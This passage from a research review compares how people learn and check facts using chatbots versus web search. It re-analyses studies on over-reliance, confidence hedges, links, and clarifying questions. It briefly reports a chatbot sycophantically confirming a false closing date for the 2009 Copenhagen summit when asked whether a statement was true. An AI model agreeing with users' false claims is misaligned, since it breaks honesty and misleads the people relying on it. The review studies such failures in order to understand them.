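| Antioxidants for female infertility | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Traction for low back pain | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

On the last two questions, 22 people using a search engine and a chatbot did worse than chance. They came away believing that both treatments work, and were much more confident than before. One possible reason is that much of what people find about a treatment explains how it might help, and it takes a careful review to show that it doesn't. If so, someone who looks for agreement between sources will find plenty. One participant stopped searching after concluding, "Two sources say that it's very likely to help".

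The totals for each tool are also misleading because they combine easy and hard questions. People were right in 77% of cases with web search alone, 76% with chat alone and 47% with both, but 13 of the 17 chat-only cases were on the two easy questions, which nearly everyone got right. The published figures imply that, on the two hard questions, people were right in five or six of 11 cases with web search alone, five or six of 29 with both, and at most one of four with chat alone. These differences don't show that the chat misled people, because someone who quickly found a good page had no reason to open the chat.

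In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate either, though those who consulted more AI sources did slightly better. The researchers had chosen questions on which web pages conflict or mislead, so the result may not hold for simpler facts. Some participants tended to reject the chatbot's answer when they thought a question was too hard for it, which made them more accurate when the answer was wrong but less accurate when it was right.

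So the choice of source matters when people check answers. On the traction question, a user would have done better checking one Cochrane review than several ordinary web pages.

### What people say about checking

People describe themselves as more careful than most of these observations suggest. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, and another 51% said they do selectively. Yet fewer than one in five chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey said they had cross-checked health information, and Mittal and colleagues found only seven instances of checking in 98 diary entries from ChatGPT users.

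Respondents to Warren and colleagues' survey said they double-checked answers only to a moderate degree. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise. They said they most often checked by looking online, reviewing the chatbot's sources or seeing what other internet users had said. About 39% said that high stakes prompted them to double-check. Some of the 38% above may have used "always" to mean whenever it matters.

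There is evidence that the gap isn't mainly caused by people exaggerating to look responsible, though some may. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) gave 290 Americans a questionnaire on how critically they use AI, including how much they verify. Their scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with a standard measure of the tendency to describe oneself too favourably.

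A more likely reason is that people and researchers count different things as checking. Someone who reads an answer, compares it with what they know and finds nothing odd may feel that they have checked it. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct". A false answer that seems normal always passes this kind of check, and the user can honestly say they check whenever there is reason to.

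People can also end up using answers they distrust because it takes less effort. One of Capra and Arguello's students didn't trust the chat and mentioned news stories warning against it, but began copying its answers straight into their notes as the time limit approached. In Wardle and colleagues' study, 15 of the 27 participants said they used information from AI tools if it helped them look further, even though many doubted it. That isn't over-reliance, provided they do look further.

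### When not checking makes sense

Checking every answer would waste time. Suppose two in every hundred answers about boiling eggs are wrong, it takes ten minutes to boil a new egg after a wrong one, and a check takes one minute. Someone who checks a hundred answers spends 100 minutes to save at most 20. For a question about mixing two medicines, a wrong answer could do so much more harm that a minute's check is worthwhile even if errors are very rare.

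Whether a check is worth the effort depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how likely the check is to catch the error, and how much harm the error would do. People seem to think about the harm, since they often mention the stakes. They have more trouble judging how likely an error is, because a false answer can look just like a true one. And as the traction question shows, a quick search may be unlikely to catch the error.

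The people who checked nothing in Yazan and colleagues' experiment may have been sensible, since a right answer earned them only 10p and questions such as the number of plant species in Colombia had no bearing on their health. All six questions had the same low stakes, so the experiment can't show whether these people would check an answer about their own medicine. But 82 people looked up every answer for the same reward, which suggests that some people check out of habit.

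### The effect of being watched

People may check more when a researcher is watching. Wardle and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the information and why, which would remind almost anyone to think about trust. Yazan and colleagues' participants knew that an extension was recording the pages they visited, and they had a search button in front of them. The researchers also removed people who finished in under five minutes and agreed with the chatbot every time. This is a normal way to exclude people who aren't paying attention, but it may also exclude those who rely on chatbots most.

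Assigned questions probably have the opposite effect, because people have less reason to check an answer they will never use. It is hard to know which effect is larger, but reactions to Google's AI summaries give a hint. None of Wardle and colleagues' participants said they would stop at the summary, and five said they skipped it. Moran and colleagues avoided mentioning AI at first and let people search as they normally would. They found that people often didn't need to visit any pages after reading the summary. People may have got used to the summaries, which were new in 2024 and familiar by 2025. They may also have been more willing to stop at the summary because nobody was asking whether they trusted it.

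## Experiments comparing ChatGPT with web search

In several experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or a search engine. Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but Mittal and colleagues followed people for eight days and then tested what they had learned.

### Eight days of learning about food

The researchers recruited 80 people on Prolific and assigned 40 to ChatGPT and 40 to Google without AI summaries. All used generative AI moderately often and had some knowledge of and interest in nutrition. Each morning they received a subtopic, such as how to plan meals for weight loss or how to read a nutrition label. They spent at least ten minutes on it with their tool and then wrote a diary entry about what they had done. The researchers don't report which version of ChatGPT participants used or whether it searched the web.

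Mittal and colleagues sorted the entries from the second day onwards using Ellis's model. These are some of the contrasts:

| What the entry described | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsing without a definite aim | 9% | 44% |
| Filtering by personal relevance | 44% | 49% |
| Filtering by the credibility of the source | 0% | 31% |
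| Taking away facts or principles | 66% | 97% |
| Taking away something ready-made, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |
| Checking against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Ending unsatisfied | 12% | 11% |

One day's prompt invited all participants to seek advice for their own age or fitness goal, but Google users rarely started with personal details. One Google user looked up the recommended amounts for a balanced meal, while a ChatGPT user began by giving their height, weight and activity level and asked how much protein, fat and carbohydrate to eat. ChatGPT users could also easily continue an old conversation and get answers tailored to what they had said the day before.

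A narrow question can be as good as a broad one. Someone who only wants to know how much protein to eat gets the answer sooner by giving their weight, but they read less about the subject as a whole. The test at the end was mostly about the subject in general, so a person could have got exactly what they wanted from ChatGPT and still scored badly.

The same goes for the ready-made plans. One person asked how much of each nutrient makes a balanced meal, and ChatGPT replied with a meal plan and offered a grocery list. This person had always found meal planning "overwhelming" and intended to leave it to ChatGPT after the study. Mittal and colleagues worry that such users will have less reason to learn the principles. They are probably right, though many people would be content not to learn them.

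The percentages are less reliable than they look because the 98 ChatGPT entries came from only 14 people, who wrote seven each. As few as five people could have written all 32 entries with a narrow start, and one person wrote two of the three entries about checking another source. Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the counts as measurements.

The difference in filtering by credibility is better supported. Google users described it in 43 entries, and nobody had more than seven entries, so at least seven of the 21 Google users did it. None of the 14 ChatGPT users did. The difference may be due as much to the tool as to the people, because someone who reads a single answer has no list of publishers to choose from.

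### Losing control of the search

Some ChatGPT users disliked having their sources chosen for them. "I prefer to seek out my own sources", one wrote, adding that they liked to decide how much detail to read. A Google user described using Reddit and a blog for practical tips but other sources for the science.

Users could steer ChatGPT's answers only by rewording their questions, and this often failed. One asked how to lose weight and kept getting advice on gaining muscle as well. Another got two separate answers in an unfamiliar layout and wrote, "It made me second-guess my query." ChatGPT's suggestions also distracted users, as when it was "eager" to supply a sample meal plan to someone who had asked about something else.

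Mittal and colleagues call this extra work meta-cognitive load, the effort of monitoring and directing one's own thinking. This seems to conflict with an experiment in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, in which people who did online research with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those who used a search engine. Both can be true, because reading one answer is easier than comparing several pages, but ChatGPT's repeated changes of subject add work that reading a page doesn't.

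Despite the loss of control, ChatGPT users also ended only slightly more of their entries unsatisfied than Google users did (12% compared with 11%). The quotations show that some people found ChatGPT frustrating, but not that most did. However, the most frustrated people may have left the study before writing many entries.

### The test result

The final test had nine scored multiple-choice questions and four written tasks, such as planning three days of breakfasts. Scores could range from 2 to 17. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 and the Google group 12.86. The standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores vary, were 2.32 and 2.21.

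To judge the size of the gap, one can divide it by the standard deviation of the two groups combined:

pooled SD = √[(13 × 2.32² + 20 × 2.21²) / 33] ≈ 2.25

d = (12.86 − 11.62) / 2.25 ≈ 0.55

By convention, this is a medium-sized effect. If scores follow a bell curve, about 71% of Google users would score higher than the average ChatGPT user. But the estimate is very imprecise because the groups had only 14 and 21 people. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.4 points in ChatGPT's favour to 2.9 points in Google's.

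The paper reports a t-statistic of −1.523 and a p-value of 0.069. A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least this large if the tool made no difference. For groups of this size, this t-statistic gives a p-value of about 0.14 if gaps in either direction count (two-sided) and about 0.07 if only gaps in Google's favour count (one-sided), so the reported value appears to be one-sided. The p-value of 0.261 for the short initial test also appears to be one-sided, since the two-sided value would be about 0.52.

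A one-sided test is fair if researchers predicted the direction beforehand and would have ignored the opposite result. Mittal and colleagues asked *how* ChatGPT affects learning, which leaves both directions open, so the two-sided value is better. By that value, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The result misses the usual 0.05 threshold on either test, which Mittal and colleagues acknowledge, though they also call it a trend.

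This isn't good evidence that the tools are equal either. If the true effect were 0.55, an experiment with 14 and 21 people would detect it only about a third of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the researchers would have needed about 53 people in each group to finish.

### The 45 people who didn't finish

The ChatGPT group lost 26 of its 40 members and the Google group lost 19 of its 40. Some left because the diaries and screenshots were too much work, and the researchers removed others who kept submitting poor entries. After these losses, random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups are comparable.

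Suppose the ChatGPT and Google groups each began with 20 strong learners, who would score 15 with either tool, and 20 weaker learners, who would score 10 with either. Each group then loses 11 weaker learners. The Google group also loses 8 strong learners, while the ChatGPT group loses 15, perhaps because strong learners like to pick their own sources.

| | Strong learners left | Weaker learners left | Average score |
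|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5 | 9 | 11.79 |
| Google | 12 | 9 | 12.86 |

The Google group now scores 1.07 points higher, nearly the gap in the real study, although the tool had no effect on anyone. The bias could equally be in the opposite direction. If ChatGPT caused the less persistent learners to drop out, the 14 who stayed would be unusually good, and the real study would understate the harm.

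The people who finished had similar scores on the opening test, 1.64 out of 3 for ChatGPT and 1.48 for Google. This is somewhat reassuring, but three questions about nutrition can't measure patience or enthusiasm. Mittal and colleagues note that the higher dropout fits with ChatGPT being more frustrating to use. If frustration was the reason, the final scores are also harder to trust, because the people who finished in each group would differ in how much frustration they tolerate. Giving the final test to everyone, including those who had stopped writing diaries, would have avoided much of this problem.

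### Two questions out of nine

Mittal and colleagues also compared the groups on each multiple-choice question and found significant differences on two. On the question about interpreting a flavoured yogurt label, 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group answered correctly (p = 0.01). On the question about animal and plant protein, 21% of the ChatGPT group and 57% of the Google group did (p = 0.04).

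If the tool made no difference, nine independent tests at the 0.05 level would give at least one false positive up to 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). The simplest correction divides 0.05 by nine, which lowers the threshold to 0.0056, and neither question's p-value is below that. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory.

A plausible explanation for the yogurt label is that ChatGPT users had been told about labels without seeing a real one, which they complained about. One compared the advice with packets in the pantry, and another planned to look for examples on Google.

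The paper reports that the groups did about equally well on this question before the study, with 64% of the ChatGPT group and 62% of the Google group answering correctly. Those percentages give an odds ratio (the ChatGPT group's odds of a right answer divided by the Google group's) of about 1.1, but the paper gives 0.56. If the Google figure were 76% (16 people instead of 13), both the odds ratio and the p-value of 0.47 would match exactly. In that case, the people who finished the study in the Google group would already have been ahead on labels, and would have improved by less than the paper suggests.

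For the protein question, the authors point to a bias in ChatGPT's answers. One participant said that ChatGPT "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat". The correct option was about combining plant proteins, so this explanation may be right, but it relies on a handful of diary entries.

The study gives good reason to think that people explore a subject differently with ChatGPT, and in particular that they compare sources less. It doesn't establish that they learn less, and it makes no claim that the habits recorded in the diaries led to the scores. It also covered only one hobby-like subject, which is a poor guide to how people behave when they have a worrying symptom.

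### Faster, until the chatbot is wrong

The earliest experiments focused on speed and accuracy. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) gave 95 Americans three tasks and an imitation of either ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, or Google. By their own timing, the chatbot users took an average of 11.4 minutes and the search users 18.8, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. The chatbot users were also more satisfied, rating their experience 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.3 (d of about 0.6), but the two groups trusted their tools about equally.

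Average scores were nearly the same, at 8.55 out of 10 for the chatbot and 8.77 for search. But this hides opposite results on different tasks:

| Task | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Name the first woman in space and her age at the time | 10.00 | 8.19 |
| List five websites for booking a particular flight | 9.81 | 9.74 |
| The same, counting only links to that flight | 5.00 | 8.88 |
| Check three statements from a news article | 5.83 | 8.37 |

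The tie therefore depends on which tasks the researchers happened to choose. With a second fact-checking task, search would have won.

One of the statements to check gave the wrong closing date for the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, and 71% of the chatbot users marked it as true. The chatbot agreed with the statement when the researchers asked whether it was true, but gave the right dates when they asked when the conference was held. This is one example from an old model, but an open question is no harder to ask and gives a sycophantic chatbot less to agree with.

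*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 90 Americans chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. People using a tool based on GPT-3.5 took an estimated 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those using a search engine. They also rated the experience higher, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.1. On four routine choices the groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%.

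For the fifth choice, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the model often got wrong, giving the figure with the rear seats up when the task called for the seats down. 47% of the chatbot users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search users, but the two groups rated their tools equally reliable afterwards.

The accuracy of the chatbot's answers depended heavily on what people typed. Thirty of the 51 chatbot users asked just one question, often by pasting in the instructions, and 23 of them received a wrong answer and accepted it. The 11 who sent at least four queries all got correct figures and chose the right car. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, even though it was oddly small for a large car.

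Whether chatbot users or search users are right more often depends on how often the model is wrong. If one choice in a hundred were like the fifth, where the model was wrong, chatbot users would be right about 95% of the time and search users 92%, a difference few people would notice. If one in five were like that, as in the experiment, chatbot users would be right about 86% of the time and search users still 92%.

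### Trust and one-sided questions

In *Trusting the Search*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) had 21 people, mostly students, look up health questions such as how to lower one's heart rate. Everyone used both Google and ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 without web access. Participants trusted the information from ChatGPT more, rating it 4.05 out of 5 compared with 3.77 for Google (p = 0.017). They also trusted ChatGPT itself more, at 3.58 compared with 3.31 (d = 0.55).

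Participants trusted ChatGPT more than Google, but they were no more inclined to use it for health questions in future (3.52 against 3.57 for Google). The researchers didn't score the answers for accuracy, so it's unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. Many participants said that commercial content had made them warier of Google.

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) studied selective exposure, the habit of seeking information that supports what one already thinks. They asked 115 Americans to research a controversial question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. Participants used either a search engine or one of two GPT-4 chatbots, only one of which gave links. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents, which were balanced between the two sides.

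The main measure was the percentage of a person's queries that favoured their existing view minus the percentage that went against it. This averaged 1.5 points with the search engine, 15.0 with the plain chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links (d = 0.76 and 0.60 compared with search). Adding links to the chatbot made no difference. Chatbot users sent about 3.5 queries each, so the difference from search amounts to roughly one extra one-sided query for every two people.

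People's opinions hardly changed in any group, and the groups' essays were equally one-sided. But when people then read an article on their own side and an opposing one, chatbot users rated their agreement with the first 1.8 or 1.9 points higher on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for search users. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neutral chatbots still gave balanced information in reply to slanted questions, which would explain why chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than search users' essays. In their second experiment, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made people's queries even more one-sided.

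### Learning from summaries

The largest body of evidence on learning comes from Melumad and Yun, who ran seven experiments with 10,462 people. They report that people risk developing shallower knowledge from a chatbot's summary than from web search, even when the core facts are the same (abstract reproduced in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). They argue that searchers learn more because they have to find and combine the sources themselves.

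Participants wrote advice based on what they had learned. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated this advice without knowing which tool the writers had used. According to infoDOCKET (2025), the raters found the advice from chatbot users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Independent ratings of people's advice are better evidence of learning than their own reports of what they learned. But advice reflects effort as well as knowledge, and someone who has just read a tidy summary may simply write less. PsyPost points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People affected by the results might have tried harder with either tool.

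*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) found no such difference. The researchers assigned each of 194 people a topic, such as school uniforms or a ban on bottled water, and either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed the arguments they knew before and after using the tool. Chatbot users listed an average of 2.77 new arguments, and search users listed 2.58. The quality of their reasoning was also almost identical, at 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4. The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would do worse on both measures.

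This is more informative than a null result from a small study, because the 95% confidence interval rules out a disadvantage for the chatbot of more than about 0.4 arguments, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The measure is rougher, though. Yu and colleagues had planned to subtract the number of arguments people listed before from the number they listed after, but most people didn't repeat their earlier ones, so they counted only the new ones. Someone who knew a lot but was tired of typing would therefore appear to have learned little.

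### Why the results differ

The experiments used different tools and set different tasks, which makes some of the conflicts less surprising.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Time, compared with search | Accuracy or learning | Satisfaction or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 39% less | Equal overall, worse at fact-checking | More satisfied, equal trust |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | About half | Equal, except where the model erred | Better experience, equal reliability |
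| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4 without web access | Not compared | Not measured | Higher trust |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4 with 47 documents | Similar | Essays equally one-sided | Not compared |
| Mittal and colleagues | ChatGPT, version not given | Not compared | Lower score, possibly by chance | Equally satisfied |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 46% more | Equal | Equal |

Chatbots saved the most time on questions with a definite answer, where people can stop as soon as they find it. Yu and colleagues instead used a task about the school uniform debate, and chatbot users spent longer on it than search users (479 seconds compared with 329). They may have taken longer because they had long replies to read or because they were more absorbed, but they didn't learn more than the search users.

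People clearly preferred the chatbot in both 2023 experiments, but not in the two from 2026. The novelty may have worn off, or people may like chatbots better for quick answers than for learning about a subject. The tasks also differed between the two years, so these studies can't separate the two explanations.

The results on accuracy conflict less than they seem to. Chatbot users did well when the chatbot was right and badly when it was wrong, because few of them questioned its answers. Newer models probably make fewer of these particular mistakes, but people still have trouble spotting those that remain, as Yazan and colleagues found with GPT-4.1.

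How well people learn from each tool may depend on the kind of knowledge. Melumad and Yun conclude that search is better for learning how to do something, according to infoDOCKET, and the nutrition test also asked people to apply what they knew. Listing arguments for and against school uniforms is a different skill that suits a chatbot, since a typical reply is already a list. Most people also know the main arguments before they start, so they have less to learn from either tool.

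The evidence that people ask narrower questions is more consistent, though "narrow" meant different things in different studies. Mittal and colleagues found that people asked more personal questions about nutrition, and Sharma and colleagues found that they asked more one-sided questions about politics. This doesn't seem to change people's minds quickly, since about two thirds of the participants in Yu and colleagues' study kept exactly the same opinion whichever tool they used.

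None of the experiments in the table clearly tested a chatbot that searches the live web, as ChatGPT now can. The closest is Sharma and colleagues' chatbot with its 47 documents. Web search would probably have corrected the date of the Copenhagen summit. It might not have helped with the cars, because a specifications page can list cargo space with the seats up and down, and a chatbot can still pick the wrong figure.

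Most of these experiments also limited each person to one tool. A clean comparison requires this, but in ordinary life people can switch. Someone who can't learn to read a yogurt label from ChatGPT can search for a picture of one or look at a real one.

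## Design changes tested with users

A chatbot's wrong answers look much like its right ones. Designers have tried to help users tell them apart by changing the wording of answers, adding reasons or links, and having the chatbot ask questions before it answers. They have also tried to address complaints that answers are too long, generic or irrelevant. Experiments on these changes have had mixed results, and some changes that users like also make them less likely to notice a mistake.

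### Saying "I'm not sure"

An obvious remedy is for the chatbot to admit doubt in a few words at the start of an answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in September 2023 with 404 people in the United States, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions.

Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. One group saw the answers unchanged. In two other groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web.

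| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. They also made people less keen to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). The group without AI did best because the AI search engine was wrong half the time, a much higher error rate than a current chatbot has on most everyday questions.

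The hedges in this experiment were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If a share *w* of the hedged answers is wrong, the average gain in percentage points is

8.4*w* − 3.0(1 − *w*)

This is positive only if *w* is more than about 26%, so by these figures a chatbot should hedge only where it has at least a one-in-four chance of being wrong. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time and hedges at random would make its users slightly less accurate. For the impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 43%. These thresholds are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

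First-person hedges may have worked partly by making people wary of the whole system. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. Wariness would also explain why people in the first-person group were less keen to use the system again.

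Kim, Liao and colleagues review earlier studies which found that language models' expressions of confidence and doubt match their accuracy poorly. As further support for showing uncertainty, they cite a test by Spatharioti and colleagues that highlighted the uncertain parts of a search answer.

The choice of words matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different phrases:

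| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 judgements, and the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" means little. The gap between 4% and 88% is far too large to be chance. It is also much larger than the effect Kim, Liao and colleagues found, perhaps because the hedged answers in their study went on to give reasons and links. Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its guidance for designers, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises teams to test them with their own users.

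### Reasons, links and contradictions

Users also complain that they can't see what an answer is based on. ChatGPT usually gives reasons, and often links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began the research for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions in June 2024. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the person ended up agreeing with it.

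The same people then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT how confident it was or why it might be wrong. They changed only three of 47 answers, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in eight. A button labelled "challenge this answer" might reassure people more often than it leads them to correct an answer, though the sample was very small.

In August 2024, the researchers ran an experiment with 308 Americans and an invented chatbot called Theta. Participants answered eight obscure yes-or-no questions. Theta answered each question in one sentence and was wrong on half of them. The researchers added a paragraph of explanation to Theta's answers, three working links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves.

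| What came with the answer | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 22% | 4.9 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 5.5 |
| Links | 73% | 32% | 5.4 |
| Both | 80% | 23% | 5.6 |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as appropriate reliance requires. But adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit when Theta was wrong.

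The best design for overall accuracy depends on how often the chatbot is right. By these figures, links alone are better than the combination only if the chatbot is wrong more than about 43% of the time. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, people would be correct in about 77% of cases with both and 71% with links alone. But this average treats all mistakes as equal. For a question about mixing medicines, it may be worth losing some correct answers to catch more dangerous mistakes.

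The researchers also chose unusual questions, ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. People may find it easier to reject a wrong answer on a subject they know.

Links raised people's confidence, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and gave links, confidence was half a point higher than with an answer alone, although people had opened a link in only 28% of these cases. Much of the extra confidence therefore probably came from people who hadn't opened a link.

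People who opened a link under a wrong answer were correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the pages were real, relevant and generally accurate. The broken or irrelevant links that chatbots sometimes give would presumably help less.

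Contradictions in an answer can also make people warier. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People were correct 30% of the time with these three explanations, compared with 17% with the other wrong ones. With only three questions, the difference could be partly due to their topics.

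Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. This is a sensible idea, but they didn't test it. Users might also assume that an answer without highlights can be trusted, even though most of Theta's wrong explanations contained no contradictions.

### An assistant that won't answer

A more ambitious approach is to teach people to judge sources while they search. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, built a chat assistant that appears to the right of the search results and introduces itself as a "Digital Literacy Copilot". It asks users how they would judge a source and suggests habits such as lateral reading (leaving a page to see what other sites say about it), but it doesn't answer their question.

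The researchers recruited 261 people on Prolific and gave each of them one of three health questions from Mayerhofer and colleagues' study, on antioxidants, melatonin or traction. Two of the three screens had an AI summary above the results, and the researchers had set up this summary to give the wrong answer.

| Screen | Answered correctly | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 66% | 85% |
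| Results and a wrong AI summary | 43% | 64% |
| Results, a wrong AI summary and the assistant | 52% | 42% |

The group with the assistant was 14 percentage points less accurate than the group with results only. The difference (p = 0.043) missed significance only because the researchers had set a strict threshold of 0.0125 to account for testing four hypotheses. Bink and colleagues write that the two groups matched and suggest that the assistant may have offset the incorrect summary, but these figures don't support that well.

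The fairer comparison is between the two groups that saw a wrong summary. The group with the assistant did nine points better. But with groups of 92 and 81 people, the true effect could plausibly range from six points worse to 24 points better, so the experiment doesn't show whether the assistant helped.

The assistant probably took time away from searching. Nearly everyone who had it used it, usually before looking at the results, and the conversations lasted three minutes on average in a study that the researchers expected to take seven. Participants who opened a result were correct more often than those who didn't (62% against 40%). But the people who opened results most had no wrong summary to mislead them, so this gap overstates how much opening a result helped.

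Some participants appreciated the assistant. One wrote, "It made me think rather than just searching without thinking". Others wanted help with one question and were frustrated to get a lesson instead. One complained, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". The study paid participants £1, and people with a worrying symptom of their own might be more patient or want the answer even sooner.

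Shorter prompts to compare sources may work better. Bink and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Panizza and colleagues in which tips on lateral reading helped people recognise trustworthy information. But comparing sources is less useful when most of them lean the same way. In Bink and colleagues' experiment, about 39% of the search results suggested only that the treatment works, and 19% only that it doesn't. Participants' first click after a query was on a purely positive result 56% of the time and on a purely negative one 2%.

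The right answer was no for two of the three treatments, so a prompt to look for a review of clinical trials might work better than one to "check several sources", but the experiment didn't test this.

### Cards instead of paragraphs

*Beyond ChatBots* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes ExploreLLM, a prototype that Google researchers built to address the complaint that answers are long and generic. It replaces a single written reply with a set of choices. Someone who types that they want to visit Tokyo gets a page of cards, each for one part of the task, such as flights, travel documents or places to eat. Each card opens to show at least five options with checkboxes. A box for personal preferences stays on the screen throughout, and a button at the bottom turns the person's choices into a written summary.

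In November 2023, eight people planned the same trip with ChatGPT and with ExploreLLM, in less than five minutes each, while thinking aloud. Both tools used GPT-4. Seven of the eight found ChatGPT's answers wordy and generic, and several stopped it mid-reply. One of them said, "I didn't need this much text to start with."

Participants using ExploreLLM liked seeing the parts of the task at once because they worried less about forgetting something. Five of the eight liked having options to choose from. The preference box made it easier for participants to say what they wanted, though one said, "I hate having to remember what to tell it," and thought the system should have asked, as a travel agent would.

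The new layout did not improve accuracy. When one participant wanted to attend a conference, ExploreLLM looked up the previous year's event and gave the wrong city, and the error carried over into its hotel suggestions. It gave another participant a flight to an airport that doesn't exist. All the participants found the system slow.

The study is good evidence only that some people prefer cards to long blocks of text when planning a trip. The participants were a convenience sample of experienced chatbot users, and nobody scored the plans. Cards would also get in the way when someone wants a single fact, such as how long to boil an egg.

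A simpler remedy would be a control for length and detail. The experiment with Theta comes closest to testing this, because its answers without explanations were very short. After a correct answer without an explanation, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% after one with an explanation. They also rated the justification at 2.6 out of 7 for the short answers and 5.5 for the longer ones. People who complain about long answers may still want the reasons, so a control that cuts them is unlikely to satisfy these users.

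### Asking before answering

The most common complaint about ChatGPT is that it misunderstands what people want, and some users wish it would ask what they mean, as chatbots increasingly do. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of asking on 180 people, who each considered plans for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or booking a group dinner. Half got a plan straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences and then got a plan that followed their answers.

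The requirements stayed on the screen beside the chat, and two of every three plans broke one of them. In one case, a smart lock had to be in place within a week. The chatbot asked whether the user would rather fit it themselves or have someone else do it. If they chose to do it themselves, the faulty plan matched that choice but included a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | Without questions | After two questions |
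|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions made people more willing to accept any plan, but did not noticeably change how well they told sound plans from faulty ones. Some of this is a benefit. People who had answered questions asked for changes based on their own taste less often (11% of plans against 19%), presumably because the plans suited them better. If faulty plans were rare, the time saved could easily be worth the extra mistakes.

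Among people who had answered the chatbot's questions, 60% accepted a plan with a fault in a part it had asked about, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. They may have felt that part was settled, or the paragraph may have looked right because it reflected their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since real clarifying questions also involve both.

Factual errors may be even harder to notice. In a pilot study with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a statement that contradicted its source. The main experiment therefore left out factual errors.

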